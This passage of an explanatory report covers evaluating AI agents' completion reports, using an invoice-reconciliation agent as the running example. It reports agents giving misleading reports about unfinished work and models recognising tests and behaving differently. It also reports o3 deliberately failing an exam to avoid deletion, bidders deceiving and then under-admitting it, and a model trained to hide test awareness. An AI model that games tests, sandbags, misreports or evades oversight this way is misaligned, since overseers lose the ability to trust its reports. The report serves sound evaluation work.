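Pairing works less well for misleading reports, because the rate counts only incomplete runs and the two agents may leave different jobs incomplete. The agent that finishes more work may also give misleading reports more often on the rest. Smyth and colleagues give an example from two of Anthropic's models, with 100 reviews per column. They let the models decide whether to use subagents in one experiment and prohibited subagents in another.

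| | Fable 5, free choice | Opus 5, free choice | Fable 5, no subagents | Opus 5, no subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reviews | 47 | 39 | 43 | 72 |
| Misleading among incomplete reviews | 40 of 53 (75%) | 36 of 61 (59%) | 37 of 57 (65%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Misleading among clean reports | 40 of 87 (46%) | 36 of 75 (48%) | 37 of 80 (46%) | 21 of 93 (23%) |

When given a free choice, Fable 5 completed more reviews but was more often misleading about those it did not complete. Without subagents, it completed fewer reviews and was less often misleading about the rest. Neither difference in the misleading rate is large enough to rule out chance.

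Opus 5 had not used subagents in the first experiment either. Yet when told to do all the work itself, it left 28 reviews incomplete instead of 61. A buyer who compared the two models under only one set of instructions could easily pick the wrong one for their needs. The hosting company can also affect results. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted defects when one provider ran it and 42% when another did.

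A firm can use its costs to decide which agent is better for it. Suppose agent A finishes 90 of 100 batches and gives misleading reports on 8 of the other 10, while agent B finishes 75 and gives misleading reports on 2 of the other 25. A review costs $20 and fixes any gap in the work, while an undetected gap costs $400.

| Cost per 100 batches | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Review only the admitted gaps | 8 × $400 + 2 × $20 = $3,240 | 2 × $400 + 23 × $20 = $1,260 |
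| Review everything | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The less able agent is cheaper because the firm can rely on its clean reports. If an undetected gap cost less than $70, agent A would be the better choice.

Comparing two models also requires using the same judge for both. In a small experiment with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had two models estimate whether code was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's code higher, but Gemini's estimates were about 20 points higher than GPT's for each model's code. If each model had judged only its own work, the two would have looked almost equally good.

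### False alarms

A wrong answer key can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident (section 2). To correct for this fairly, the firm should recheck successes as well as failures, because rechecking only the failures can turn failures into successes but never the reverse.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro (section 3) shows how to organise such a check. The engineers formed their own judgement before reading the automatic analysis, which reduced the risk that they would just agree with it. But they reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the audit could miss faults in the other 445.

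Ambiguous tasks are harder to judge because the missing rule may be written elsewhere. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the whole project so they could tell whether nearby code resolved an ambiguity. Suppose an invoice bills 100 boxes and the delivery note lists 98. If the firm's purchasing policy accepts a 2% shortfall and the agent could read that policy, rejecting the invoice is a real failure. If only the clerk knows about the tolerance, the firm should drop the task or add the rule.

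A judge model can also flag a report that is true but goes beyond the agent's evidence. In one case, an agent reported that installing some software components had created a file listing their versions. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation had succeeded, which normally creates the file. The human annotators accepted the claim, but Yang and colleagues' checker flagged it because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards.

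The checker wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims. At that rate, 30 accurate reports with six claims each would produce about four false alarms. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when the agent is more honest. If only 1% of an agent's claims were unfaithful, about seven in ten alarms would be false. A firm that rejects an agent after a single misleading report should therefore have a person confirm that the report is misleading.

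### False comfort

If an agent finishes every batch in the test, its misleading rate is undefined because there are no incomplete batches to count. A vendor might truthfully claim "no misleading reports", but this doesn't show what the agent does when it leaves work undone.

The definition of a finished batch can also hide problems. In their file reviews, Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent read a single line of it (section 4), and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. A firm that used the same definition would count such runs as complete and never examine what the agents reported about the unread lines.

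An average failure rate can hide a type of task on which the agent fails often. Suppose an agent fails on 50 of 1,000 invoices, which puts it exactly at the 5% mark. If 18 of those failures are among 900 ordinary invoices and 32 are among 100 credit notes, the failure rates are 2% and 32%. The expected loss from skipping a review is then $8 for an ordinary invoice and $128 for a credit note, while a review costs $20. The firm should stop reviewing the ordinary invoices and keep reviewing the credit notes.

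An agent can also avoid every misleading report by adding "some invoices may not have been fully checked" to all its summaries. The warning would be useless because it would also appear on finished batches. Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether a scoring method penalises such hedging (section 4) by trying it on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges. The firm can run a simpler check by counting how many finished batches come with an admission of missing work.

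### Acting without knowing the intent

If the agent reports 400 comparisons and the log shows 388, the cause may be an error, a trained habit or an attempt to conceal the gap (section 1). Any of these could produce the same summary and log. For the same reason, AISI uses "cheating" for prohibited actions without necessarily implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

Judging intent requires other evidence. If the agent made fewer false reports when it knew that someone would check the log, concealment would be more plausible, though knowing about the check might also make an honest but careless agent more careful. Notes in which the agent planned to hide the gap would be stronger evidence, but their absence would prove little because models often leave their cheating out of their written reasoning (section 5).

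The finance manager doesn't need to know whether the false report was deliberate before restricting the agent, because an innocent error can cost the firm just as much. The restriction is also easy to reverse. If the firm has a clerk enter all new bank details and later finds that a faulty file reader caused the false report, it will have lost a few minutes of work a month, whereas leaving the permission in place during the investigation could cost it $90,000.

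## Agents that behave differently under evaluation

The invoice firm wants its test to show how the agent reports in an ordinary month. If the agent recognises the test and writes a more careful summary as a result, the firm will underestimate how often its summaries are misleading. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the agent mentions the test.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

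An agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) are open to researchers. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to distinguish real users' prompts from prompts in published tests. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. When the models answered 1,000 test prompts three times each, at least 93.9% of every model's outputs showed no sign that it had noticed a test. The models had information that could reveal a test, but they did not necessarily use it, and the probe may have picked up some other difference between the prompts.

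Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models doing simulated coding work often raised the possibility that they were being tested, did the task anyway and later reasoned confidently as if the work were real.

Some evidence suggests that models can act on recognizing a test without mentioning it. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons (single units of a network) whose activity changed when a model wrote about being tested. Holding 5,000 of them at their usual level cut the rate of such statements to 1.4% or less. In the model QwQ-32B, this kind of intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests, even in runs that never mentioned a test. The written statements explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. But the same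 neurons also directly push the model towards refusing. When the researchers preserved this direct effect, about half of the drop disappeared, so recognition can't explain the whole drop.

### How well models recognise tests

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a large early study that Needham and colleagues published in 2025. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. Ordinary chats were harder to classify. The best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on them, and the humans scored 0.81. Some models spotted synthetic web pages or typical test formatting, and a few named the benchmark. All the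 models guessed "test" too often.

Results for two later Claude models show why how often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites figures from AISI that Anthropic published in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who counted only mentions would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests.

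O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the same system card and gives the same rates for mentions, but puts recognition at 72% for Opus 4.5 and 80% for Opus 4.6. The recognition figures may differ because AISI has used more than one way of asking. Both sets show recognition rising while mentions fell, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

A recognition rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, just as an agent's yes answers about real purchase orders mean little without foils (section 5).

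Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, so a lack of frequent mentions doesn't show that the results are reliable. METR (2026) recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

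### Why asking the agent is a cue

Nobody asks an invoice agent in ordinary work whether it is being tested, so the question itself suggests a test. The Decoder reports that in the study by Needham and colleagues, just seeing a control question sometimes alerted a model that it was being tested.

If the firm asks the agent before a batch whether it is being tested, the agent will do the work with the idea of a test in mind. Asking afterwards can't affect the finished batch, but it can lead the agent to look back for clues it may not have noticed at the time. A yes then shows that the agent can recognise the test when asked, but not that it did so while working. A no is also inconclusive, because the agent may have noticed the test without admitting it.

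Souly and colleagues put the question at the end of a finished transcript. The invoice firm can do the same with a copy of the run, so the question doesn't enter the agent's memory before the next batch. The firm should also ask the question, in the same words, after real work to measure the rate of false alarms.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Donnelly and colleagues summarise three studies that seem to disagree about whether evaluation awareness affects what models do.

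| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen and colleagues (2025) | Passages about being tested in the model's written reasoning | Covert actions | The rate changed |
| Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) | Knowledge about evaluations, acquired in training | Safety on benchmarks | Models may score safer, even without mentioning a test |
| Knecht and colleagues (2026) | Statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models | The models' answers | Small effects at most |

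Schoen and Knecht both inserted or removed text in the models' reasoning, but they studied different behaviours. Whether anyone is watching is clearly relevant to a model considering a covert action, but may not be to one answering a question. This could explain why the results differ, although no single study compared the two outcomes under the same conditions.

Deckenbach's result is easier to reconcile with Knecht's. If knowledge about tests can affect a model without appearing in its reasoning, editing the reasoning may change little. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, written statements explained only a small share of the drop in refusals, which fits this account. Knecht's finding is therefore good evidence that the words in the reasoning matter little in those models, but weaker evidence that recognizing a test matters little.

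Test awareness may not change behaviour in the same direction in every model. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, strengthened or weakened the internal signal for test awareness, and safety-related behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. An operator therefore can't correct test results by subtracting the same amount for every model.

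These studies measured refusals, covert actions and answers, but not forecasts or completion claims, so any effect on an agent's self-reports is an inference. The most natural guess is that an agent will report unfinished work more carefully when it suspects a test, and Smyth and colleagues say their rates of misleading reports may be a lower bound for this reason. But an agent that has learned to look successful to a grader (section 4) might overclaim more when it recognises a test.

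The direction of the effect on forecasts is harder to guess. An agent might become more cautious, or it might understate its ability on purpose. Barkan and colleagues told their agents that they were testing the accuracy of the estimates (section 3), and the Claude Sonnet models still became more overconfident as they worked. Knowing about a test evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts, but the experiment can't show whether that knowledge changed them, because every agent was told.

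### Looking for recognition inside the model

A developer can try to detect from a model's internal activations when it has recognised a test without saying so. Checking this method requires knowing when the model recognised a test, which neither its answers to questions nor the source of the prompt can establish. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a "model organism", a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it.

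Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to keep both the symbol and any mention of tests out of its reasoning. The model then added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8% of its answers to real users' prompts. When the researchers told the model in its instructions that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts they tested.

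The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested three kinds of method, none of which had any information about what the symbol meant:

- Linear probes look for a pattern that separates tests from real use.
- The Jacobian Lens translates activations into words that the model is inclined to produce.
- Activation Oracles are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations.

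The best versions of the three methods had median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively across four sets of prompts. On one of the four sets, none did clearly better than chance. These figures may overstate how well the methods work, since they come from the best of many versions. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet reliable, even in what they regard as an easy case.

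However, the symbol is an imperfect record of whether the model recognised a test. Its use depended strongly on exam-like formatting but hardly at all on whether a request was suspicious, even though the original model often identified suspicious requests as possible tests. On two sets of agent tasks, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3% of runs even when the instructions announced an evaluation. A method that correctly detected recognition would have been marked wrong whenever the model recognised a test but omitted the symbol. The study also covers only one model and one way of training it.

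The invoice firm can't inspect its agent's activations. But if a vendor says it looked inside the model and found no awareness of the test, the firm should give that claim little weight for now.

### When something depends on the answer

An agent may also change its answers because it has something to gain or lose. O'Brien describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry exam and read in a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the exam. The model had every reason to think it was taking a test, but the threat of deletion seems to be what changed its behaviour.

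Consequences can matter outside tests too, for example when an agent competes for work. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 tenders in industries from technology consulting to retail. Each bidder received a private profile of its abilities, limitations, costs and timelines, and its only goal was to win the contract. A client chose between two bidders based on their public statements, and an auditor compared those statements with the private profiles.

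Six models took part, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention deception and each bidder made a single proposal, the auditor found at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions. Sessions averaged between three and four false claims. Explicit permission to deceive raised the range only slightly, to 90–98%.

The false claims rarely worked at first, since no model won more than 10% of these tenders. Each model then reviewed a past session and rewrote its own instructions. Afterwards the models won 20–48% of tenders, and falsehoods appeared in 90–98% of sessions. The share of deceptive statements also rose for every model, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

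The researchers also asked the bidders about their own honesty. After a neutral review, or one that encouraged honesty, the bidders acknowledged all the deception the auditor had found. After a review that encouraged deception, Gemini acknowledged only 67% of it and Qwen3-Max 70%. An agent may admit to false claims it made while competing, but an operator shouldn't rely on this. Falsehoods were also so common here that a bidder that always confessed would have looked accurate.

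The experiment doesn't show how much of this behaviour was due to the stake, because all the bidders were competing and there was no group with nothing to win. The abilities they misstated belonged to invented companies, and the models may have treated exaggeration as part of the role. GPT-4o, an older model, acted as both client and auditor, although Ying and colleagues report that its judgements agreed closely with human annotators'.

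In a software trial, as in a tender, the vendor wins a contract if the agent does well, but the agent need not be told this. A buyer should therefore avoid telling the agent things like "We will renew your licence if this batch goes well", which reveals the test and adds a stake to the result. The buyer should also ask the vendor whether the trial version has instructions about impressing customers, since those would be part of the configuration under test.

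### Making the test look like real work

Souly and colleagues describe AISI's simulated coding work, the best-documented attempt at a realistic test. They started with Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the agent's tool calls. The invented tools were often suspiciously convenient, and some results looked obviously fake. AISI therefore studied how the real Claude Code agent communicates with its model and built a harness that imitates its tools and instructions.

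To check how closely the simulated environment imitated real use, the researchers took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, summarised each task and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models a real run and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

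The comparison is imperfect because all the real runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated runs of its own, so differences in the models' style may have helped or misled them. A score far below 50% would also be a bad sign, because a model that consistently picks the wrong run can still tell real runs from simulated ones.

AISI mainly wanted to see whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and the models could still tell those scenarios apart from everyday coding. They often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as a fake tool result, from awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind but may do little about the second.

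An agent's awareness of being tested is less of a problem if it comes from a task that also occurs in real work. For example, an email with new bank details might make the invoice agent suspect a test. If a real fraudulent email would make it suspect a test just as much, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in real work. The firm can make the test more realistic by reusing fraudulent emails it has received.

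AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, and human reviewers judged the flagged cases they examined to be false alarms. But *Investigating models for misalignment* notes that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, which AISI's method might not catch.

How often an agent mentioned a possible test varied with the model and with what the researchers could read. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting and in 12.7% when it didn't. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3% and 26.5%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't see its reasoning. A buyer who sees only an agent's final messages will probably see few mentions of testing, even if the agent often recognises a test.

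Petri can also rewind a conversation when the model mentions a test, then try a different approach. Souly and colleagues counted the final versions separately from all the versions, because the final ones contained fewer mentions of a test. The invoice firm should be similarly careful, because if it discards and repeats every run in which the agent mentions a test, the remaining runs may show only that the agent did not mention one.

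The firm's task is easier than AISI's, because reconciling invoices is ordinary work. Even so, its test has some likely giveaways:

- The restored accounting system shows today's date, but every invoice is a year old.
- A server or folder has "test" in its name.
- A batch has 30 invoices, although real batches have 400.
- Every delivery note carries a random reference (section 6) that real notes lack.

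The firm can change the system date and rename the folders. It may have to keep the short batches and the references, since those make the test affordable or let it work without logs. It could also use both in its everyday work, so that they no longer distinguish a test.

An operator can repeat AISI's check by showing the model pairs of runs, one real and one from the test, and asking which is real. If the model is right on 50 of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so its true accuracy could still be 60%. A buyer usually can't do this check because they have no real runs to compare.

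### Scoring work that is already finished

An operator can avoid the problem of realism by scoring summaries that the agent wrote before anyone had planned a test, when there was no test to recognise. The agent may still have wrongly suspected one, since models tend to guess "test" too often, but it will presumably make the same mistake in future months.

Re-running old requests is a related method, but it gives a weaker guarantee because a model could in principle detect that its surroundings have changed since the requests were first made. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes re-running 9,000 randomly chosen requests that its staff had earlier made to Claude Code, and reports that it found no sabotage.

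In a scenario written for the purpose, Anthropic also asked models to build an alarm system inside the company and implied that every alarm would cost money. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the system, while the older Opus 4.1 sabotaged it in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic warns that the scenario was somewhat contrived, so a model's behaviour in it may depend on whether the model recognises it as a test. The re-run requests avoid that weakness, but few of them give a model any reason to misbehave.

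Finished work also provides few reports. The invoice agent writes one summary a month, so the firm gets only 12 a year. If the work was incomplete in five of those months and the agent admitted the gap every time, its true misleading rate could still be as high as 45%, by the formula in section 6. The firm could get more reports by asking for a summary every working day, but the agent might be more careful with 20 invoices than with 400.

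The agent's past work is especially useful for detecting deliberate underperformance. Suppose the agent gets 50% of the awkward invoices right in a test, but a clerk's recheck shows that it got 75% of similar invoices right in everyday work. The firm should first check whether the test invoices were harder or a tool was broken. If neither explains the difference, the agent may be holding back in tests.

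### Marked and unmarked runs

The firm can also measure the effect of announcing a test. It randomly assigns batches to two groups. One group gets the normal instructions, and the other gets the same instructions plus one neutral sentence, such as "This batch is part of a test." The firm shouldn't add a line to the normal instructions saying that the work is real, because that would be false and ordinary jobs contain no such line.

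If the misleading rate is 20% in the marked group and 56% in the unmarked group, the agent's reports depend on what it is told about the test. The firm should then disregard the 20% figure and treat even the 56% figure with caution, because the agent may have recognised some of the unmarked tests.

To test whether a stated consequence also matters, the firm can run two more groups, one given only the consequence and one given both the consequence and the announcement. The consequence could be an ordinary one, such as "We will use this summary to decide how many invoices the clerk checks."

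Finding no difference between marked and unmarked runs is much less informative. Let a be the share of marked runs that the agent recognises as tests, b the share of unmarked runs that it recognises, and d the number of points by which recognition lowers the misleading rate. If the announcement has no other effect, the expected difference is

(a − b) × d

Suppose the agent's misleading rate is 60% when it doesn't recognise a test and 20% when it does, so d is 40 percentage points. If it recognises every marked run, the result depends on how many unmarked runs it recognises.

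| Unmarked runs recognised | Misleading rate, marked | Misleading rate, unmarked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 56% | 36 points |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 95% | 20% | 22% | 2 points |

In the last row, the agent looks almost equally honest in both groups, although its misleading rate is 60% whenever it doesn't suspect a test. With 30 incomplete runs in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 points. The firm would need roughly 3,200 incomplete runs per group to reduce the margin to 2 points, and even then it would learn only that the announcement made little difference.

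The model organism illustrates this, if its symbol is taken as a sign that it recognized a test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it added the symbol to 94.3% of answers when the instructions described the conversation as an evaluation, and to 3.3% when they described it as real use. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the figures were 99.9% and 98.3%, so the model almost always recognized the test regardless of the instructions. Even if recognition had turned every misleading report into an honest one, the two MMLU groups would have differed by only 1.6 points.

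The firm can get a rough idea of b by showing the agent copies of the finished unmarked runs and asking whether they were tests, though the problems with asking still apply. If the agent identifies most of them as tests but rarely mistakes real work for a test, the firm should make the test more realistic before comparing the groups again.

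## What a passed test does and does not show

Suppose the invoice agent left 30 ordinary batches incomplete during the test and admitted the gap every time. The finance manager would like to conclude that the agent's summaries can be trusted from now on. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The test tasks represent the real work.
2. The ground truth is right.
3. The sample is large enough.
4. The agent reports at work as it did in the test.
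5. The configuration stays the same.

A careful tester can largely secure the premises about ground truth and sample size (section 6). The other three premises link the test to the work, and running more batches of the same kind does little to support them.

### Do the tasks represent the work?

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, but whose owner lives in a snowy region and drives it through snow on nearly every trip. The invoice firm could have the same problem. Suppose the agent skips the delivery note whenever it is in German. German notes appear in 1% of test batches, but the firm then takes on a German supplier whose notes appear in 30% of batches. There is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that 30 test batches contain no German note. If they contain none, a careful agent and a careless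 one produce the same results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

Srivastava turns this into a general limit. Let ε be the share of test inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, δ the share at work, and m the number of randomly drawn tests. If every triggered report is false, the average error of any estimate of the risk at work is, in the worst case, at least

(δ/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

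For the German notes this is 0.075 × 0.74, or about 5.5 percentage points, however clever the statistics.

Building the test from real work is the obvious remedy, and there is good evidence that it helps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new OpenAI model write it instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, including deceiving users about the use of tools, and later compared these predicted rates with those in real use. Over three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

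That figure is weak evidence that individual forecasts were accurate, because a high correlation on such a scale mostly requires telling common misbehaviour from rare. Forecasts were typically within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but a trick that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses, 21 times as often as predicted. For the same release, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, although it was usually more accurate where rates had changed substantially.

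Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. So the invoice firm needs more than realistic invoices. If the purchase-order lookup sometimes times out in the real accounting system but never in the restored copy, the test won't show how the agent reports a timeout.

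A buyer who tests on the vendor's sample invoices is worse off. OpenAI repeated its experiment with WildChat, a collection of older chats that users had agreed to make public. OpenAI expected this collection to miss some failures because people may not volunteer sensitive chats and because the use of AI has changed since. The forecasts were weaker but still informative.

### Does the agent report at work as it did in the test?

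*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the simplest argument from a passed test. In its example, there is a 50% chance that a coding assistant is misaligned, and a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. A misaligned assistant would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so by this argument, passing them all lowers the odds that the assistant is misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

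The argument assumes that the 1% is the same in tests and at work. A misaligned assistant that recognised every test and behaved well in it would be certain to pass all 1,000, so the odds would stay even. Kovařík and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. This can happen without any intent to deceive. In one experiment they describe, a researcher bred digital organisms and checked their replication rates in particular episodes to avoid fast replicators. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except those.

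### A game in which the agent cannot recognise the test

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) uses game theory to work out when testing helps against an agent that would exploit it. The players are a principal, here the firm, and an agent. Only the agent knows whether it is aligned or misaligned. In each round the agent takes a good or bad action, here a truthful or misleading report. The firm chooses the number of tests, N, and a rule for deciding from the results whether to hire the agent. If hired, the agent acts once more, and only this last action has consequences.

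| Payoff | Good action at work | Bad action at work | Not hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | +G | −1 | 0 |
| Aligned agent | +G | −1 | 0 |
| Misaligned agent | −1 | +R | 0 |

If an agent always knows whether it is in a test, it takes the good action in every test, whether it is aligned or misaligned. A misaligned agent then takes the bad action outside tests. Because both types produce the same test results, those results don't show which type the agent is.

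Now suppose the agent remembers no earlier round and cannot tell a test from work. It has to take the good action with the same probability, p, in every round. If the firm hires only after N good actions, the misaligned agent can expect a payoff of

pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p]

The first factor is its chance of being hired, and the bracket is its payoff at work. With p = 0 it never gets hired, and with p = 1 it gets hired but gains nothing it wants. Its best choice lies in between:

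p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The table shows this calculation for R = 9, where the agent gains nine times as much from the bad action as it loses from the good one.

| Tests | Good actions by the misaligned agent | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 30 | 87% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.001% |

More tests make the agent behave better in each round, but they also give it more chances to make a mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger, so adding tests makes the agent less likely to pass. The firm benefits even from a misaligned agent that passes, because after 30 tests that agent still takes the good action at work 87% of the time.

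Clearing the agent's memory matters because tests of an agent that keeps its memory are harder to make useful. The firm could keep such an agent guessing by drawing the number of tests at random, but Chen and colleagues show that these tests are useless unless the firm can bind itself to follow the draw. The reason is that the last possible round can only be real work, so a misaligned agent will certainly take the bad action then. A firm that knows this won't hire the agent at that point unless it would have hired it without any test.

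Real agents usually get some clues about whether they are being tested or at work. Given enough rounds, the test can still expose a misaligned agent, as long as every clue that appears at work also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. At the invoice firm, an agent that saw 400 invoices instead of 30 would know it was at work. The firm should therefore include a few full-sized batches in the test, although each takes as much effort to prepare as 13 small ones.

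The model assumes that the firm can simulate the task and judge every action correctly, which is harder for long, open-ended jobs than for invoices. It also assumes that the agent calculates its best strategy, which today's agents may not do. The negative result holds even if they don't, because an agent that learned in training to report carefully only when a task looks like a test would defeat a recognisable test just as well.

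### What recognition does to a clean record

There is a serious case that tests can now be realistic enough. In the OpenAI study, the new models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the rebuilt conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, makes a similar comparison and finds normal levels of spoken test awareness in the safety tests, except in those where someone tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. Suspicion of being tested does not make a test misleading if it is equally common in real use (section 8).

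However, Beam's developer counted only what the model said, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. The OpenAI result comes mainly from single chat responses, which are easier to reproduce than a month of work in an accounting system. The firm therefore has to consider what a clean record would mean if its agent recognised most of the tests.

Suppose the agent misreports 40% of the time at work, but recognises 90% of tests and reports truthfully in those. It still misreports in 40% of the tests it fails to recognise, so the firm sees a misreport rate of 0.10 × 40% = 4%. The agent's chance of getting through 30 opportunities in testing without a misreport is 0.96³⁰, or 29%.

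| Tests recognised | Misreports in testing | Chance of none in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.00002% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 89% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The firm would need about 3/0.04 = 75 opportunities for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misreport, using the approximation in section 6. If the agent had not been able to recognize tests, six would have been enough.

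The table assumes that each run gives the agent a separate chance to recognise the test. This probably understates the agent's chance of passing, because the clues tend to be the same in every run. If the server's name contains "test", an agent that notices it once will notice it every time. If the agent had a 90% chance of recognising the test in every run and a 10% chance of recognising it in none, it would pass 90% of the time instead of 29%, and adding more batches would not lower that rate.

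### Does the configuration stay the same?

A vendor can change an agent without changing its name (section 1), and so can the company that hosts the underlying model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software calls a model) over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the hosting companies about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

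A vendor could fairly answer that 160 of the 189 endpoints showed no change, and that many of the detected changes may have been harmless technical adjustments. But if a similar share of endpoints changed in every four-month period, about four in ten would change within a year. The buyer can ask for a fixed version, but an endpoint can keep a dated model name while the configuration behind it drifts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses this problem.

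It is hard to guess from a change's description whether it is harmless. In the experiments reported in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), well-meant additions to the instructions improved some measures of output format, use of sources and instruction following, and worsened others.

An outsider can detect some changes to a model at low cost. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that looks for inputs on which a model is almost evenly split between two possible next words. Even a tiny change to the model can alter how often it produces each word, so the tester only has to send those inputs repeatedly and count the results. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead describes sending one fixed set of ordinary prompts to every endpoint and accumulating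 evidence of change over time.

Both methods show that something changed, but not whether the agent's reports got worse. They also need direct access to the model, which a buyer of a finished agent often lacks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also recognise unusual audit queries and send only those to the original model.

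Even a frozen configuration can behave differently later. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update whose change was timed to take effect months later. An invoice agent with a memory can change without a timed update, because what it stores in its first months of work becomes part of its later input.

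### Why a failure usually tells more than a pass

A misleading report in a test shows that the agent will mislead even when tested. If recognising a test never makes an agent less truthful, it misreports at work at least as often as in the test. Suppose the agent gives misleading reports on 12 of 30 incomplete batches. By the Wilson interval (section 6), its rate of misreporting in testing is then at least about 25%, and the firm should expect at least that rate at work.

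A clean test record does not by itself limit how often an agent might give misleading reports at work. If the agent gave no misleading reports in 30 incomplete batches, its true rate in testing could still be 9.5%. If it recognised 90% of the tests and reported truthfully in those, its rate at work could be ten times as high, or 95%.

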